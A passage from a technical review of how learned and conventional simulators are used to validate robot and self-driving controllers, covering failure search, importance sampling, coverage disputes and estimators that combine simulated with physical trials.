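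Google DeepMind's larger study compared eight versions of a controller on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The whole project included more than 1,600 physical trials. The simulator ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. The team then tested the best version in scenes with an added coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object to pick up. The simulator correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would reduce success the most and soft toys the least. Its predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.86 with the real ones, but with so few kinds of change, that result could owe a lot to chance.

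Other world models vary widely in how well their predictions match real outcomes. ProWorld's predictions correlated at 0.95 with real outcomes across 12 controller-task pairs, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for two rival models on the same pairs. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88, based on 20 physical runs per controller. With so few runs, the measured success rate of a controller that succeeds half the time has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so even a perfect simulator would show a correlation below 1.

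*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports one of the highest correlations, 0.983 for six controllers, but it used an easier, open-loop test in which the world model only replayed each controller's action sequence. Replay does not guarantee good agreement. In *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026), the correlation was 0.61, and the model reproduced only a third of the real successes.

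### Rankings, success rates and safety violations

The evidence for learned simulators is strongest when they are used to rank controllers. A developer with eight versions of a controller can reasonably use a well-tested simulator to choose which two to try on the robot. However, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar versions may misrank a new kind of controller that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the simulator. The ranking of a controller trained inside the same simulator is especially suspect.

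Success rates are less reliable and can be too high or too low. The Veo simulator's rates were too low, while ProWorld's were too high for weak controllers. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), an earlier version of the WorldGym study, compared a learned model with a conventional simulator and found both errors. The model underestimated success for actions like those in its training data and, more dangerously, overestimated it for unfamiliar ones. Physical trials can correct such a bias statistically, provided that it stays the same for the controller under test.

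The studies' evidence on safety violations consists mostly of examples. The DeepMind team edited hazards into scenes and looked for unsafe behaviour. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told "Quick, grab the red block!" and shut a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close it. The team rebuilt these scenes with props and saw the same behaviour on the real robot. This is a useful way to find hazards without putting people at risk. But the study gives no rate of violations, so it does not show how many hazards the simulator missed or how many false alarms it raised.

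Scoring only task success can also hide safety violations. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), which reran the WorldGym tasks, notes that the AI judge is given frames 0, 20 and 40 of each run. A robot could knock someone's hand between those frames and still get a full score for moving a carrot.

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) comes closer to measuring safety. It compared six versions of a driving controller on hazardous lane changes and late braking, and the simulated rankings matched those from real vehicles. The correlations were −0.88 and −0.84, presumably negative because one scale counts failures and the other rewards avoiding them. With only six versions, the 95 per cent interval for the weaker correlation runs from about −0.98 to −0.1. A regulator also cannot learn from a ranking whether the best version brakes late once in a thousand kilometres or once in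 a million.

World models may be least accurate near the point where a controller starts to fail. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models with two conventional robot simulators. It used pairs of scenes in which a small change, such as moving a basket, lowered the controller's success rate. For one of the simulators, 95.2 per cent of the world models' predictions understated the drop. A developer who used such a model to set the limits of an operating domain would probably set them too wide. The world models also often predicted the wrong type of failure, and their estimates of how often each type occurred were off by an average of 16 to 34 percentage points.

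Simulations of the events that make world models attractive are the hardest to compare with physical results. Waymo's model can generate a tornado or an elephant in the road, but the company's announcement includes no such comparison, and a physical test with an elephant would be difficult to arrange. In Britain, the driving-software company Wayve and the University of Warwick are working on a government-funded project called DriveSafeSim. EVMagz describes it as an attempt to establish whether generative world models can be used in formal safety evaluation.

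## Searching simulations for rare and dangerous failures

A good controller passes almost every simulated test, so testers learn very little from most randomly chosen tests. They therefore use software to search a simulator for the few situations where the controller fails. Some searches only find faults for engineers to fix. Others also estimate how often those faults would occur in normal use, which is much harder.

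### From an operating domain to a confirmed failure

The tester starts with the operating domain and lists what can happen in it, such as another car cutting in on a motorway. Each item becomes a scenario with adjustable numbers, or parameters. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, describe a cut-in with just two parameters: the gap Δ*d* when the other car starts to move across, and the speed difference Δ*v*. The other car then holds its speed. Ignoring reaction time, the tested car must brake at

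*a* = (Δ*v*)² / (2Δ*d*)

or harder to avoid a collision. If it is 10 metres per second faster than the other car, a 20-metre gap requires 2.5 metres per second squared, which is moderate braking. A 5-metre gap requires 10, which is more than most cars can manage even on a dry road. Liu and colleagues use the required braking to sort cases into five levels, from trivial to infeasible. They skip the two extremes, because a crash that no driver could avoid reveals nothing about the controller.

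The tester also needs a definition of failure that a program can check. For a car, a collision is an obvious failure, but the right definition can be harder to identify. Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues tested software for search-and-rescue drones (*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, 2026). If the operator takes manual control and the drone completes its planned mission anyway, the run is a failure, although a simple check for mission completion would count it as a success.

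When the search finds a failure, the tester runs the same test again, because some simulators give different results for identical inputs. Ideally, the repeat test uses the version of the software that the vehicle will run. An engineer interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, said neural networks can behave differently after they are converted to run on a vehicle's smaller computer.

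The last step is to find out whether the fault lies in the controller, the simulator or the rule used to judge the run. Impossible physics is one sign that the simulator is at fault. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared simulated and real J-turns, in which a reversing car spins round to face forwards. Some simulated tyres produced about 4.9 times the force of gravity, which no tyre can do on asphalt.

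Another check is to repeat the failure in other simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three of its simulators. This removes many false alarms, but it can discard a real failure that only the most accurate simulator reproduces.

### Four ways to search

| Method | What it needs | What it produces | Main weakness |
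|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | A model of how often each situation occurs | A failure rate | Spends nearly every run on safe situations |
| Importance sampling | The same model, and a good guess at where the failures are | A failure rate from far fewer runs | A bad guess can give a wrong rate that looks precise |
| Adaptive stress testing | A model of disturbances, and a measure of how close each run came to failure | The likeliest failures it can find | Gives no failure rate |
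| Learned adversarial traffic | Records of driving or crashes | Dangerous encounters, and a rate if the method tracks their probabilities | Simulated drivers may act as no real driver would |

In adaptive stress testing, a learning program tries to make the controller fail. At each step, it chooses disturbances, such as a gust of wind or a sensor error. It earns a reward for causing a failure and loses points for using unlikely disturbances. The usual score adds up the logarithms of the disturbances' probabilities, so the most probable route to failure scores highest. Suppose a drone would crash after either a gust that occurs once in 10,000 flights or three small sensor errors in a row, each with a probability of one in ten. The three errors together have a probability of one in 1,000, so they score higher than the gust, even though each error alone looks harmless.

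*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes an influential early use of the method, in which Lee and colleagues looked for the most likely paths to a mid-air collision in tests of a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. Engineers can use a list of the most likely failures to decide what to fix first. But the probability of the most likely failure is not the total probability of all failures, and a search may keep returning small variations of the same failure.

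Learned adversarial traffic consists of simulated road users trained to create danger. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) trained a traffic generator on records of human crashes. When set to produce sideswipes, the generator did so in up to 14.7 per cent of runs, compared with at most 1.2 per cent for an ordinary traffic predictor. Any generator can raise the crash rate by steering straight at the tested car, so the study also checked that the cars' relative positions resembled those in real crashes. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) criticizes existing generators for biases in how simulated drivers behave, how their vehicles move and how often each situation occurs.

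### Estimating a rate from deliberately dangerous tests

Let *x* stand for everything that happens around the controller in one run, and let *P*(*x*) be its probability in natural traffic. Random sampling draws *n* runs from *P* and uses the share that fail to estimate the probability of failure. If the true probability *p* is small, the relative error is about 1/√(*np*). Estimating a one-in-a-million probability with a 10 per cent relative error therefore requires 100 million runs, of which about 100 would fail.

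With too few runs, the estimated probability of a rare failure is usually zero. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), a comparison of methods for analysing systems with random behaviour, includes a case of automated cars changing lanes. Random sampling found no collisions, while a method called splitting put their probability at around one in ten million. Splitting works in stages, each time copying the runs that come closest to a collision and continuing from there. If one run in ten gets from each stage to the next, seven stages correspond to a probability of one in ten million, without the need to simulate ten million complete runs.

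Importance sampling instead draws the runs from a different distribution, *q*, in which dangerous situations are more common. It then corrects for the change with a weight:

*p* ≈ (1/*n*) Σ *w*(*x*ᵢ) *I*(*x*ᵢ), with *w*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) / *q*(*x*).

Here *I*(*x*) is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. A failure that the tester has made 10,000 times as likely counts for one ten-thousandth as much.

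Suppose that under *q* one run in 100 fails, and that every failure has a weight of 1/10,000. The average contribution per run is 1/100 × 1/10,000, or one in a million, which is the correct failure rate. Ten thousand runs under *q* contain about 100 failures, as many as 100 million random runs would, so the error is again about 10 per cent. At one second per run on a single computer, the test takes less than three hours instead of more than three years.

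### How the estimate goes wrong

The saving depends on the weights being nearly equal. Suppose that half of the one-in-a-million failure probability comes from cut-ins, which the tester has made more common. The other half comes from pedestrians stepping out from behind a bus, which the tester did not think of and left at its natural frequency. In 199 out of 200 tests of 10,000 runs, no pedestrian failure occurs, so the estimate is about half the true rate, with an apparent error of only 14 per cent. In the remaining test, a single pedestrian failure with a weight of about 1 raises the estimate to 100 times the true rate. The estimates average out to the true rate, although hardly any of them is close to it.

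*q* therefore needs to cover every important kind of failure. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) trains several versions of *q* so that each can specialize in different failures. DNV recommends a "defensive mixture", in which some runs come from natural traffic. If half of them do, no weight can exceed 2, so one unusual run cannot dominate the result as easily. But the mixture would not fix the test above, because 5,000 natural runs would almost never include a failure that occurs once in two million.

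Long runs with many vehicles can also produce very unequal weights, even when the tester changes the probability of each action only slightly. A run's weight is the product of one ratio for every action whose probability has changed. A thousand ratios of 1.01 multiply to about 21,000, while a thousand of 0.99 multiply to about 1/23,000. *“Curse of rarity” for autonomous vehicles* (2022) notes that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why most earlier driving tests of this kind covered only short scenes with few road users.

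An error in *P* is worse, because the results don't show it. If real drivers cut in dangerously three times as often as simulated ones, the real rate of cut-in failures is three times the estimate. If a failure requires two independent events, and each is three times as common in reality as in the model, the real rate is nine times the estimate.

A reader also has to check which distribution *P* represents. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) tested an adaptive cruise control whose design model assumed braking of 8 metres per second squared. With braking of only 3, about 0.85 per cent of the starting conditions that the design model had rated safe led to a collision. The paper gave every combination of distance and speed the same probability, so the figure is a share of starting conditions, not a crash rate. Cars that seldom follow each other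 closely would crash less often.

### Accelerated driving tests

*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to keep the weights manageable in long drives through traffic. The surrounding vehicles behave naturally almost all the time. When a crash becomes possible, the method changes the behaviour of only the most dangerous vehicle, so the ratio for every other action is exactly 1 and does not affect the product. The method finds that vehicle by multiplying the natural probability of each manoeuvre by the estimated chance that it would cause a crash.

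Two years later, the group used reinforcement learning to train the dangerous vehicles. Very few moments in ordinary traffic are relevant to a crash, so a network trained on all of them learns almost nothing useful. The group therefore trained its networks only on data from safety-critical moments (Michigan Engineering, 2023). Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) reported in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* that this made testing between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster. They also drove a real automated car on motorway and urban test tracks while its software received simulated traffic. This is the best-known result on accelerated driving tests, and it made statistical testing in busy traffic look practical, although the speed-up does not show that the traffic model was accurate.

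Liu's group, which includes several of the same researchers, has since tried to improve the model. Its simulated drivers sometimes overlook a nearby vehicle, and the group adjusts how often they do this until the mix of crash types matches real statistics. The correction is sensible, but the statistics come from crashes between human drivers. If drivers treat a robotaxi differently, for example by cutting in more boldly because they expect it to brake, the model will be wrong again. The method also uses a model of a human driver to predict which manoeuvres will be dangerous, so it may be slow to find failures that no human would have.

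*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, using simulation and a physical test track. The study estimated Autoware.Universe's crash rate at 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human average. A 2025 version of the study describes about 3,500 simulated drives that took 936 hours on cloud computers.

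The result is a clear warning about Autoware but a weak test of importance sampling. At one crash every 330 miles, about 33,000 miles of random simulated driving would give the same rate to within 10 per cent. A commercial robotaxi that crashes once in a million miles would be a harder test, and the rate from accelerated testing could also be compared with the fleet's record.

### How many simulated failures recur on real machines

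Chambers and colleagues used physical flights to test failures they had found in simulation. They ran 11,160 simulated drone flights in 248 hours, varying when the operator sent a command and what the drone was doing at the time. Seventy-seven runs failed, and the team reduced these to 11 distinct failures. Three came from mistakes in the team's rules for judging a run. The team left two more out of the physical flights, one because they could not control satellite reception outdoors and the other because the test could have crashed the drone.

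That left six failures to try on a real six-rotor drone, and four recurred. While hovering, the drone ignored a command to land, and during take-off it ignored both an attempt to take manual control and an order to return. In the fourth failure, it switched rapidly between two flight modes, and the pilot had to step in to prevent a crash. The other two failures involved the geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone must not cross, and the simulator apparently modelled the geofence badly.

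Six is a small sample, and the 95 per cent interval for four out of six is 22 to 96 per cent. These faults were also in the software's logic, which was the same in the simulator and the drone. Failures that depend on camera images or tyre grip may recur less often.

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports eight track runs of two pedestrian tests that the Apollo driving software had failed in simulation. Five runs were unsafe, including one in which the car braked, inched forward while the pedestrian dummy hesitated, and hit it. If a failure recurs in five out of eight runs, a single physical run will miss it 38 per cent of the time, but three runs will all miss it only 5 per cent of the time. Testers should therefore repeat a physical trial before concluding that the simulator was wrong.

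The study also included real-world runs of tests that the car had passed in simulation, which is the only way to check whether the simulation gives false confidence. None of the clearly safe tests became unsafe, but one marginal test did. In another run, the closest distance was 1.94 metres, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

Engineers who test industrial robots gave similar accounts in *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025). The failures generated by a search were familiar to them from their work with real robots, but at least one engineer said they would still retest them physically.

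Physical trials are too expensive to repeat every simulated failure, so testers have to choose which ones to try. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) use each result from the real system to correct the simulator's predictions for similar situations. They then pick situations that are dangerous according to the corrected predictions and different from those already tried. This method found up to twice as many failures as other methods did with the same number of expensive tests. In two of the four tasks, however, the "real" system was another simulation.

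### The dispute over simulated mileage

Developers often cite the distance their software has driven in simulation. In October 2026 Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2007, dismissed American claims of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident as technically meaningless. He told Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, that developers who cite such a figure must also report the weather, the road conditions and the vehicle's equipment, and give evidence of how simulated miles relate to real ones. His main objection is that nobody has a criterion of coverage, which is a way to show that the tests include every kind of dangerous situation. Without one, he said, there is no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe. Sifakis has an interest in the subject because he advises CaoCao Mobility, a Chinese ride-hailing company that plans to run 100,000 robotaxis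 by 2030.

Distance alone is poor evidence of safety, because ten billion miles could be the same quiet road driven ten million times. *SimFusion* (2026) compared a fast, crude simulator with a slow, detailed one, and the crude simulator ran the most tests but found the fewest failures. Similarly, in 18 months, with thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights, the drone developers found only one of the eight genuine faults that the targeted search found in 248 hours.

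The developers' best answer is that they use simulated miles to find faults and real miles to prove safety. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that a company cannot encounter every rare event on the road before its cars have to handle one. Waymo's simulated traffic reacts to the car, and a separate AI "Critic" looks for bad driving in tens of billions of simulated miles as well as on real roads. The company's low rate of injury crashes on real roads is good evidence that its whole development process works, including the simulation. In a new city or after a major software update, though, Waymo has to rely on simulation until it has a new record on the road.

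Sifakis goes too far, though, if he means that no statistical claim is possible without a list of situations. Random sampling from the right distribution includes each situation as often as it really occurs, whether or not anyone has listed it. If simulated traffic were a perfect copy of real traffic, 10 billion miles without a crash would be enough to put the crash rate below 3 per 10 billion miles. The disagreement is therefore about how closely simulated traffic matches real traffic.

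A claim of 10 billion crash-free simulated miles deserves doubt. Waymo's cars are involved in an injury crash about once every 1.5 million miles, counting crashes that other drivers cause. At that rate, 10 billion miles would include more than 6,000 injury crashes. A simulator that produces none is probably much easier than the road, or the figure leaves out crashes that the software did not cause. A regulator could ask any developer with a fleet to show that its simulated traffic reproduces the fleet's actual crash rate.

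### The state of coverage measures

For ordinary software, coverage is easy to define as the share of a program's statements or branches that tests have run. Sifakis (2026) points out in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that this does not carry over to neural networks, because tests that activate every neuron could still miss situations that matter for safety.

Researchers therefore measure coverage of the outside world or of the requirements. *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reviewed 26 publications. Twelve measured the share of written requirements tested, eight the share of scenarios, such as a lane change, and six the share of situations the vehicle could face. All three measures depend on a list that someone has drawn up, so a tester can reach 100 per cent coverage without testing a hazard that nobody thought to list,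 such as a mattress on the motorway.

Even a complete list leaves gaps in testing. Ten factors with five settings each, such as five kinds of weather and five road layouts, give nearly ten million combinations. Testers can include every pair of settings in a few dozen tests, but a failure may require three particular settings at once. In Tempe, the woman was crossing in the dark, away from a crosswalk, with a bicycle. Each combination also contains a continuous range of speeds and distances. *Automatic Generation of Scenarios for System-level Simulation-based Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) therefore distinguishes coverage of the abstract list from coverage of what happens in the simulation runs. If the simulated car brakes early and a planned cut-in never happens, the test does not cover a cut-in.

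Some methods try to reduce the number of tests by assuming a controller that passes a hard test will also pass easier ones. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to concentrate on the most critical cases, and found major defects in four open driving systems. Sifakis now writes that experiments do not support the assumption for AI drivers. A car that gets through a crowded junction may fail at the same junction with fewer vehicles.

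This also weakens the certificates that Liu and colleagues propose. They treat each passed test as covering a neighbourhood of similar cases, with larger neighbourhoods for easier tests, and calculate a confidence level from the total coverage. In their cut-in example, they set the probability of a hidden failure near a passed test to zero, so the confidence level is only as reliable as that assumption. Testers can check the assumption by making passed tests slightly easier and running them again.

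## Combining simulated and physical trials in one estimate

Developers usually have a few physical trials and many simulated ones, and would like to use both to estimate how often a machine fails. A sound way to do this is to use the physical trials to correct the simulated average. How much this helps depends on whether the machine fails in the same situations in simulation as in physical trials.

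### Why the results cannot simply be pooled

In the invented braking trials used earlier, the real car failed in 30 of 1,000 situations (3 per cent) and the simulated car in 50 (5 per cent). Suppose the developer simulates another 100,000 situations and the simulated car fails in 5.2 per cent of them. Pooling these with the 1,000 physical results gives a failure rate of 5.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of only 0.14 percentage points either way. The physical trials alone give a rate between about 2 and 4 per cent.

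The pooled figure is precise but wrong because 99 per cent of the data come from the simulator, which is too harsh. If the simulator were too easy, the figure would be just as precise but would create false confidence.

Paired trials, which run the same situation in simulation and on the machine, solve this problem. In the 1,000 pairs, the simulator's failure rate was 2 points too high, so the developer can subtract 2 points from the 5.2 per cent and get 3.2 per cent. The extra simulations are still useful because they suggest that the 1,000 paired situations were slightly easier than average. The simulated car failed in 5.0 per cent of those and 5.2 per cent of the others.

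### Control variates and Sim2Val

A control variate is a cheap measurement that rises and falls with an expensive one. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use simulated results as control variates for physical ones. Their estimate of the average physical result is

μ̂ = (1/*n*) Σ (*F*ᵢ − *βG*ᵢ) + (1/*k*) Σ *βG*′ⱼ.

Here *n* is the number of paired trials, *F*ᵢ is the physical result of pair *i*, and *G*ᵢ is its simulated result. The tester only simulates a further *k* situations, and *G*′ⱼ is the result of situation *j*. The weight *β* sets how much the simulated results count. If *β* is 0, the formula gives the plain average of the physical trials.

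The simulator's bias cancels out if both sets of situations come from the same source, because *βG* then has the same expected value in each sum, and the formula subtracts it once and adds it once. This works for any fixed *β* and any simulator, although a bad simulator makes the estimate less precise.

To find the best *β*, note that the two sums use separate runs, so their variances add:

Var(μ̂) = (1/*n*)[Var(*F*) − 2*β*Cov(*F*,*G*) + *β*²Var(*G*)] + (1/*k*)*β*²Var(*G*).

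Var(*F*) and Var(*G*) measure how much the physical and simulated results vary between situations, and the covariance Cov(*F*,*G*) measures how far they vary together. The expression is quadratic in *β* and is smallest when

*β* = *k*/(*k* + *n*) × Cov(*F*,*G*)/Var(*G*).

Putting this value back in gives

Var(μ̂) = (1/*n*)(1 − *ρ*²*k*/(*k* + *n*)) Var(*F*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between the physical and simulated results of the same situation. Physical trials alone have a variance of Var(*F*)/*n*, so the bracket shows what the simulator adds. With unlimited simulation it shrinks to 1 − *ρ*², and no amount of computing can take it lower.

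For the braking trials, *β* is about 0.39, essentially the difference between the real car's failure rate in situations where the simulated car failed (40 per cent) and in those where it passed (1 per cent). This gives an estimate of 3.1 per cent. The verdicts agreed in 96 per cent of trials, but most of that agreement came from easy passes, so the correlation is only 0.50. The 100,000 extra simulations therefore cut the variance by about a quarter, which reduces the margin of error only from 1.06 to 0.92 percentage points.

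### How many physical trials the simulator saves

Suppose a tester would need *n*ᵣ physical trials without a simulator. To find how many pairs give the same precision, set the two variances equal:

(1/*n*)(1 − *ρ*²*k*/(*k* + *n*)) = 1/*n*ᵣ.

Multiplying out gives *n*² + (*k* − *n*ᵣ)*n* − *n*ᵣ*k*(1 − *ρ*²) = 0, and the positive solution is

*n* = ½[−(*k* − *n*ᵣ) + √((*k* − *n*ᵣ)² + 4*n*ᵣ*k*(1 − *ρ*²))].

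With a baseline of 1,000 physical trials, 10,000 simulation-only runs and a correlation of 0.7, the equation becomes *n*² + 9,000*n* − 5,100,000 = 0, so the tester needs about 535 pairs. With a correlation of 0.3, the last term becomes −9,100,000 and the tester needs about 918 pairs.

| Correlation | Pairs needed with 10,000 further simulations | Pairs needed with unlimited simulation |
|---|---|---|
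| 0.3 | 918 | 910 |
| 0.5 | 768 | 750 |
| 0.7 | 535 | 510 |
| 0.9 | 206 | 190 |

The saving depends on the square of the correlation, so a moderately good simulator helps less than its correlation suggests. The last column shows that 10,000 runs already achieve nearly all of the possible saving. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) points out more generally that adding cheap simulated data does not bring a proportional gain, because physical data stay scarce. Past a certain number of runs, the money is better spent on a more accurate simulator or more physical trials.

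### Prediction-powered inference and SureSim

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, reached a very similar formula from a different direction. Prediction-powered inference combines many machine-made predictions with a few trusted measurements. Their method, SureSim, treats simulated runs as the predictions and physical trials as the measurements:

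μ̂ = (1/*n*) Σ (*Y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ) + (1/*N*) Σ *f*′ⱼ.

*Y*ᵢ is the physical score of pair *i* and *f*ᵢ is its simulated score. The first sum, the correction term or "rectifier", estimates the simulator's average error. The second, the simulation term, is the average score *f*′ⱼ over *N* further simulated situations. The main version of SureSim also includes the paired simulations in the second average, which uses the data slightly more efficiently.

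This is the Sim2Val formula with *β* fixed at 1. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, traces the idea behind both methods to a formula that survey statisticians published in 1976.

Fixing *β* keeps the method simple, but a weak simulator can then make the estimate less precise. The correction term is less noisy than the physical trials alone only if the differences *Y* − *f* vary less than *Y* does. In the braking example they vary more, because the verdicts differ in 40 situations and the real car fails in only 30. The variance is 0.040 for the differences and 0.029 for the physical results. A developer who applied the plain correction would therefore get a less precise estimate than by ignoring the simulator.

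SureSim's main advantage is that its confidence interval is valid for any number of trials, as long as the scores have known limits, such as 0 and 1. The method tests each possible average with imaginary bets against it as the results come in. It rules out an average if the bets would have multiplied the stake enough, and the interval consists of the averages that remain.

### What the methods saved in practice

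Luo and colleagues tested Sim2Val on real cars by reconstructing recorded drives in a simulator. Each simulation replayed two seconds of the recording, and then the driving software took over for eight seconds. Badithela and colleagues used a robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and built a 3D model of each object from a single photograph. They scored each physical attempt from 0 for no grasp to 1 for full success.

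| Test | Method | Pairs | Further simulations | Correlation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car at junctions: distance to nearest vehicle | Sim2Val | 138 | 781 | 0.995 | Variance 83% lower |
| Car on bends: distance from lane centre | Sim2Val | 75 | 423 | above 0.9 | Variance 74% lower |
| Four-legged robot: error in speed | Sim2Val | 200 | 400 | 0.07 | Variance 0.3% lower |
| Robot arm trained only on a tomato | SureSim | 60 | 700 | 0.70 | About 25% of hardware trials saved |
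| Robot arm trained on seven objects, four positions | SureSim | 60 | 2,100 | 0.59 | Just over 20% saved |
| The same arm, three easier positions | SureSim | 60 | 2,100 | −0.05 | No saving |

At the junctions, a tester without the simulator would have needed 807 drives to match the precision of 138 pairs of real and simulated drives. The number of simulations limited the improvement, since a correlation of 0.995 could in principle remove 99 per cent of the variance. The correlation is probably this high partly because of what was measured. The distance to the nearest vehicle depends largely on the surrounding traffic, which the simulator copied from the recording. It would be unwise to expect the same correlation for near misses.

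For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues tried to improve a nearly useless simulator's predictions by training a small neural network to predict the physical result from the simulated one and the commanded speed. Training on 50 of the 200 pairs raised the correlation to 0.62, but it left only 150 pairs for the estimate, and the variance fell by just 6 per cent. The paper equates the gain to 38 per cent more physical trials, but that figure leaves out the pairs used for training. A 6 per cent fall in variance is equivalent to only about 6 per cent more trials. The approach works better when the training data come from elsewhere. In a separate test on the nuPlan driving simulator, a network trained partly or wholly on other kinds of scene improved the estimates while using fewer of the pairs, or none.

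In the tomato experiment, the arm's average physical score was 0.246, and the simulator gave 0.188 for the same objects and 0.174 for the 700 new ones. Pooling the physical and simulated scores would give 0.180. The correction instead adds 0.058, the difference between the physical and simulated scores for the same objects, to 0.174 and gives 0.232. The variances suggest that a perfect version of the method could have halved the number of physical trials. The actual saving was about 25 per cent, partly because the interval had to be valid with only 60 pairs.

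These savings also depended on carefully pairing simulated and physical trials. A robot can succeed once and fail the next time from almost the same position, which hides any agreement with the simulator. Badithela and colleagues therefore used the same random seed for simulated and physical trials, and for each physical starting point they averaged 20 simulated attempts from slightly different positions.

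In the three easier positions, the arm's average score was 0.983 and the simulator's was 0.932. This gap was smaller relative to the scores than the one in the tomato experiment, yet the simulator did not help. The arm almost always succeeded, and the simulator's scores did not predict which few attempts would go wrong. The differences between the paired scores varied twice as much as the physical scores themselves. This is discouraging for safety work, because a system that is nearly ready for use should also succeed almost every time.

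### When there are too few pairs to judge the simulator

In practice, the tester has to estimate *ρ* and the best *β* from the same scarce pairs. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated the effect of this in *No Free Lunch*. If results follow a bell curve and simulation is unlimited, the correlation must exceed 1/√(*n* − 2) before the simulator improves on physical trials alone. The threshold is 0.24 for 20 pairs and 0.13 for 60. For the 200 pairs with the four-legged robot, it is 0.071. The measured correlation was 0.073, so that simulator was about at the threshold.

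Intervals can also be too narrow. If a tester picks the *β* that makes these pairs look most consistent, then measures the remaining error on the same pairs, the error will look smaller than it is. Badithela and colleagues make this criticism of Sim2Val. In their tests on artificial data with 100 pairs, its intervals missed the true average too often at the less strict confidence levels, and more simulation made the problem worse. Luo and colleagues acknowledge a small bias in the estimate and suggest choosing *β* from separate data. Mani and colleagues recommend splitting the pairs in half, choosing *β* on one half, applying it to the other, and swapping. This removes the bias but raises the correlation needed to benefit.

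SureSim's guaranteed interval is the better choice for a safety case, even though it is sometimes wider than Sim2Val's. Some narrow Sim2Val intervals are overconfident, and a reviewer cannot tell from the data which ones.

Small demonstrations of these methods need the same caution. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied prediction-powered inference to a robot grasping task, using three sets of 20 paired simulated and physical trials. The physical trials alone gave success rates from 55 to 75 per cent. After correction, the standard deviation between the sets fell from 11.5 percentage points to 2.6, and one estimate moved from 55 per cent to 66, close to the reference value of 65 from a larger set of trials. But simulation and reality agreed in only 41 of the 60 pairs, a correlation of about 0.32. By the Sim2Val formula, a correlation that low should reduce the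 standard deviation by about 5 per cent, so most of the 77 per cent reduction was probably luck.

### Trials must come from the conditions of use

The simulator's bias cancels only if the paired situations and the extra simulated ones both represent the conditions in which the machine will operate. If engineers run their physical trials only on dry days, they measure the simulator's error on dry roads, and subtracting that error from simulations that include rain produces a number with no clear meaning. Engineers often prefer to test difficult situations, which is sensible for finding faults, but they then have to reweight the results, as in importance sampling.

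Even careful experiments can fall short of this. The extra objects in the SureSim tests came from an existing library of digital models, with no physical copies to test. In the tomato experiment, the simulated score was slightly lower for the library objects than for the paired ones. Under the correction, this difference counts as evidence that the paired objects were easier than average, but it could equally mean that the library contains a different mix of objects. Badithela and colleagues made the two sets as similar as they could and say that a proper solution needs large collections of real objects with matching digital models.

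New software creates a similar difficulty, because the old pairs describe the old controller. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this with a method that does not need pairs. It trains a network to predict results from any related data, including earlier software versions and other countries, and then corrects the predictions with a small number of new trials. With 1,000 results from each of five earlier versions of a driving controller and 200 from the latest, the variance fell by 38.4 per cent. The correction uses only new trials from the intended conditions, so it can still reveal a fault introduced by an update. However, the trials that stood in for expensive real-world ones in this test were also simulated, so it is not yet clear how much the method would save with a fleet of real cars.

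### Averages and rare failures

Both methods estimate an average. An AI driver can keep an average distance of 10 metres from the nearest vehicle and still collide once in a thousand drives, and a narrower interval around that average does not show how often it collides. Luo and colleagues say that measuring rare extremes is a critical part of validation that their method does not cover.

A tester can instead score each trial as 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, so that the average is the failure rate. This is valid in principle, but there may be too few failures for it to work well. With 60 pairs and a true failure rate of 3 per cent, there is a 16 per cent chance that the machine never fails. The Sim2Val formula then sets *β* to zero and gives a failure rate of zero with a variance of zero, which wrongly implies that the estimate has no uncertainty. SureSim would still give a valid but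 wide interval.

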